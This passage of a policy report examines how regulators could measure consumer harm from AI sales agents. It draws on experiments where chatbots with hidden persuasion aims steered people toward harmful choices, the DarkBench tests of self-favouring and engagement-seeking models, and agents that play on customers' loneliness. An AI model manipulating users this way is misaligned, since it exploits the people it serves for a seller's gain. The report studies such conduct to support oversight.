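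The experiment allows a rough upper limit on the harm. In a pilot, when the researchers offered two dollars instead of one, almost everyone took the cash, so nearly all of those readers valued their book at less than two dollars. A reader who switches books at the same price can't lose more than the value of the book she gave up. If the pilot readers were typical, the average loss from switching was below two dollars and the detriment was below about 78 cents per reader (0.388 × $2). The true figure could be zero, or negative if the chatbot led people to books they liked more.

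To estimate the harm rather than only its upper limit, researchers would need to know what each book was worth to the person who chose it. They could ask readers in both groups for the smallest sum they would accept in place of the book, and design the payment so that honest answers earn the most. The detriment per reader would be the neutral group's average value minus the persuaded group's. Dividing that by the change in probability would give the average loss per reader who switched, as long as the pitch affected value only by changing which book people chose. If the groups differed by 10 cents and the probability changed by 38.8 points, readers who switched would have lost about 26 cents each on average.

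A reader who has just heard a glowing pitch will probably overvalue her book. It would be better to ask her again a month later how much she values it, and whether she read it and liked it. These readers can no longer answer reliably, because a logistical problem led the researchers to pay them the price of the book instead of sending it.

### What the available measures miss

Measuring regret after disclosure has the advantage of relying on the buyer's own judgment. But someone must first tell her what happened, and her reaction will depend on how they explain it. Some buyers will defend a purchase out of shame. Satisfaction scores are a poor substitute. Readers who used a chatbot enjoyed choosing a book more than those who searched, but they were no more confident that the book suited them.

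Shops already record returns and complaints, and returns did not rise with either the sales agent Javo or the chatbot on the cross-border shopping platform. But few people would bother to return a $30 jar, and a viewer who believes the host is fond of her sees no reason to complain. ECC-Net (2026), the network of European Consumer Centres, uses cases from its centres to argue for clearer and stronger rules. Such cases help regulators discover a practice but don't show how common it is, because nobody knows how many people had the same experience and didn't report it.

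Willingness to pay measures the loss in money, but a pitch can change what people are willing to pay. Suppose a viewer would normally pay at most $20 for the cream, and the host's kindness raises that to $40. If she buys it for $30, she loses $10 by her original valuation but gains $10 by her new one. The most defensible valuation seems to be the one she holds once she knows how the pitch worked, although using it brings back the problem of how to tell her. Willingness to pay also makes harm to poor buyers look small, because they can't offer much for anything.

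Harm is much easier to measure when buyers pay more for an identical product. People who bought perilla seed oil through the Xiaohai accounts lost roughly 30 to 40 yuan compared with other sites' prices, even if they liked the oil. If the product is worse rather than more expensive, someone has to rank quality. This can be done with arithmetic for two funds that track the same index, but Zac and Gal had to rely on Amazon ratings for clothes. Price comparisons also leave out the hours people spend with a host and any harm to their health.

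An average can obscure large losses to a few people. If one shopper in 100 loses $3,000 and the others lose nothing, the average detriment is $30 per shopper, the same as if all 100 had wasted $30 on a useless jar. Most people would consider the first case worse, and American law also treats the two cases differently. Detecting such rare losses takes a large sample. Salvi and colleagues planned for about 400 readers per group to detect an effect of 10 percentage points. Only about 6 percent of their readers were 65 or older, or about 24 per group.

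Dependence only becomes visible over time. The companion-app experiment recorded at most ten extra minutes in a single chat, which doesn't show that a habit formed. Researchers would have to follow the same customers for months, recording what they spent, how much they saw other people and whether they tried to stop and failed. A seller could also switch off a host's personal remarks for a random half of its regular viewers for a few weeks. If lonely viewers then felt worse, they might have valued the host's company or come to depend on it. A longer follow-up might separate the two, since distress caused by dependence should fade.

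### Experiments on dark patterns and manipulative models

The classic dark-pattern experiment has the same limits as the eBook study. In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021), Luguri and Strahilevitz offered Americans a data protection plan of doubtful value. When given a plain choice, 11.3 percent accepted it. Mild dark patterns raised the share to 25.8 percent and aggressive ones to 41.9 percent. The aggressive patterns angered people, but the mild ones mostly did not. Less educated participants were more susceptible to the mild patterns.

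If the plan cost $9 a month and was worthless to the extra subscribers, the mild design would cost the average person about $1.30 a month and the aggressive one about $2.75. The experiment measured how many extra people subscribed, but the plan's value to them is a guess.

Sabour and colleagues, in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), came closer to measuring harm by designing some options to be bad for the person choosing. In their study, 233 people talked to a chatbot about financial decisions, such as purchases, or emotional ones, such as how to handle a conflict. In the financial scenarios, 35.8 percent of those who talked to a neutral chatbot moved towards a harmful option, compared with 62.3 percent of those whose chatbot had a hidden aim. In the emotional scenarios, the shares were 12.8 and 42.3 percent. Giving the chatbot a set of established psychological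 tactics made it no more effective. The researchers decided which options were harmful, so the study measured movement towards a bad choice but not how much anyone would have lost.

Benchmarks test models without human participants. *DarkBench* (Kran and colleagues, 2025) uses 660 prompts to test for six kinds of behaviour, including favouring the developer's own products and trying to keep the user chatting. It found such behaviour in 48 percent of cases on average across 14 models. A regulator could run a similar test on a shop's agent in an afternoon.

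Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports a study of 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India who talked with a model about public policy, finance or health. When told to manipulate, the model could change people's beliefs and behaviour, but results differed between topics and between countries. How often it used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how often it succeeded, which is a reason not to read too much into a count of those tactics. For example, an agent that makes customers feel guilty in every second message may sell less than one that does so once at the right moment.

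### The Commission's estimates

The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Fitness Check* (2024), which reviews EU consumer law, estimates that problems online cost consumers 7.9 billion euros a year, or about 18 euros for each EU resident. It calls the estimate conservative and finds the highest losses among younger people. In its later call for evidence, the Commission explained that the figure excludes lost time and non-financial damage such as mental harm.

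The summary gives the total but not the calculation behind it. The total is probably based on a consumer survey, since the European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2024)258* (2024) mention a survey of 10,000 people in the study that supported the review. The Commission also has a general method for measuring detriment. Researchers survey people to find out how many had a problem and how much each problem cost them, before and after any refund. They convert lost time into money, scale the result up to a country or the whole EU, and check the surveys against complaints data and sellers' websites.

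The newer figure of 13.7 billion euros comes from the impact assessment for the Digital Fairness Act. Domínguez de Olazábal reports that this is the yearly detriment the proposed measures could prevent, including the value of lost time. The older figure is a total of financial losses, so the rise from one to the other does not show that harm has grown.

Neither estimate is very informative about AI persuasion. The Fitness Check covered 2017 to 2023, when few shoppers had talked to a capable AI sales agent, and it treats the growing use of AI mainly as a future challenge for the rules. The impact assessment covers the whole package, including subscriptions, games and addictive design, and its published total has no separate figure for AI sellers.

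Surveys would also have trouble counting this kind of harm. CCPC's *Understanding Consumer Detriment in Ireland* (2024), from the Irish consumer regulator, asked people to recall problems that "caused you stress, cost you money, or took up your time". The British *Consumer Detriment Survey 2024 additional analysis* counts people who had at least one problem with a product they bought or used. Fewer than a quarter of the eBook readers noticed that the chatbot was steering them, so the others would have had no problem to report. Surveys will therefore probably miss successful persuasion, and miss more of it as the agents get better.

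An opinion article in Euronews (2025) makes the opposite complaint, that the Commission never weighed the 7.9 billion euros against the benefits of the practices it wants to regulate. The article, from an organisation that had already raised this point with the Commission, cites at least 100 billion euros in extra sales from personalised advertising. A proper assessment should count benefits, but extra sales for businesses are not an equal gain for consumers. Purchases of the knee cream were also extra sales, but the buyers gained only whatever the cream was worth beyond its price.

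### Which evidence fits which legal test

| Legal test | Most useful evidence | Is a measured loss necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Materiality (US deception law) | A randomized test showing that a misleading line changes choices, or the seller's own sales tests | No |
| Material distortion (UCPD) | The same tests, plus signs that buyers' judgment suffered, such as reversals after disclosure | No |
| Substantial injury (US unfairness law) | Detriment per shopper multiplied by the number of shoppers, or large individual losses | Yes |
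| Significant harm (EU AI Act) | Serious losses of money or health among particular people or groups | Yes |
| Harmful unreasonable decision (China's measures on human-like AI) | Purchases far beyond need, or far above the usual price | Yes, though the measures set no threshold |

In a deception case, a claim's influence on buyers is strong evidence that the claim was material. If a randomized test showed that "Only nine jars left" raised sales of a cream by 10 percent, the seller would have difficulty arguing that the claim was immaterial. The regulator would not have to determine how much the cream was worth to buyers.

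The same test is less informative about line 6, because under the UCPD an authority would also need some sign that the line distorted judgment. The authority could randomly assign people to hear the line, get useful information about the cream, or get neither. If far more buyers in the first group than in the second reversed their purchase after learning how the pitch worked, that would be good evidence of distortion.

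To show substantial injury, the FTC would have to calculate the whole formula in dollars. Small losses can add up, but then the estimate of the average loss has to be fairly precise, because an error of $5 per buyer across 10,000 buyers is $50,000. Large individual losses require less statistical evidence. If a woman bought a hundred jars of knee cream, her order records and a plausible estimate of how much she could use would probably be enough to show the loss, though not the other parts of the test.

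Significant harm under the AI Act is the hardest test to meet with an average. The eBook ceiling of 78 cents per reader would fall far short. One person's medical records, or bank statements showing that a host had used up someone's savings, would be much better evidence.

### The records a regulator would need

Conversation logs are limited evidence of harm because they rarely show what the customer did next. Tannenbaum (2026), in *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations*, searched 317 real conversations with commercial assistants, dated from April 2023 to July 2025, and found 67 requests for help with a purchase. The assistant suggested options or places to buy in 52 of them (77.6 percent). The user wrote more about the same purchase in only 18 cases, and none of those 47 follow-up messages reported or promised a purchase.

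Tannenbaum doesn't conclude from this that nobody bought anything, because the logs contain no transactions. Aiso, the company behind the study, sells services that help brands appear in AI answers. It selected the conversations for their business interest, and most are about hotels and travel. A single AI assistant labelled them, and no person checked the labels. These weaknesses affect the percentages more than the main point, that logs record advice far more often than decisions.

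Surveys have a different problem. Tannenbaum cites one from July 2026 in which 57.5 percent of American chatbot users said they had bought something on a chatbot's recommendation. That is the share of users who bought something, and the share of conversations that led to a purchase could be much lower. If each shopping conversation had a 5 percent chance of leading to a purchase, a person who had 17 of them would have a 58 percent chance of buying at least once (1 − 0.95¹⁷).

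To connect the words with their effects, a regulator would need several records from the same seller:

- the system instructions, meaning the standing orders that tell the agent how to behave, with the date of every change
- the complete conversations, including the product records and customer details that the software supplied to the model for each reply
- the rewards and example dialogues that the company used in training
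- the results of all sales tests, including tests of wording that the seller rejected
- orders, prices, returns and cancellations, linked to the conversations that came before them

The system instructions matter because similar words can have different origins. In the eBook study, the chatbots described sponsored and ordinary books in nearly identical language until the researchers told them to persuade. An investigator could repeat this comparison by running a seller's model on old conversations with and without an instruction such as "respond warmly to signs of loneliness". If the emotional lines appeared only with the instruction, the seller could hardly call them an accident. If they appeared either way, the investigator would next examine the training rewards. Companies update and retire models quickly, so the seller would have to preserve the version that customers used, or at least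 its output.

Reading thousands of conversations is now less of an obstacle because models can label the sales tactics in them. Salvi and colleagues compared their models' labels with those of two human coders. The coders had also marked about 91 percent of the tactics the models reported, and the models found about 92 percent of those the coders had marked. A regulator would still want people to read the conversations it relied on in court.

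Replaying old conversations shows what the agent would have said, but not what the customer would have done. The best evidence of customer behavior comes from the seller's own tests, which compare customers who got a particular line with similar customers who did not. Javo's trial covered 14.8 million visitors, far more than any academic study could recruit. Where no test exists, an authority could ask the seller to withhold the disputed line from a random half of its customers. Because this would reduce exposure to the line, it is easier to justify than an experiment that introduces manipulation.

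Customers' chat logs contain illnesses, bereavements and family quarrels, so an authority should normally work from samples with names removed and seek full histories only for customers with large losses. It can do this only if the logs have been kept, and China's rule on keeping livestream records does not cover a private chat on a shop's own website.

The Commission's review found that authorities and consumer groups face "a difficult burden of proof" when they apply consumer law to digital practices. BEUC wants businesses to prove compliance once consumers point to possible misconduct. It also wants the law to protect consumers from unfair practices regardless of the harm they cause. The first proposal suits AI sales agents because the seller holds almost all of the evidence and can produce it easily. The second is riskier for emotional selling, because if nobody had to show a loss or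 at least a distorted decision, a regulator would have little besides its own subjective judgment to distinguish a manipulative remark from a friendly one.
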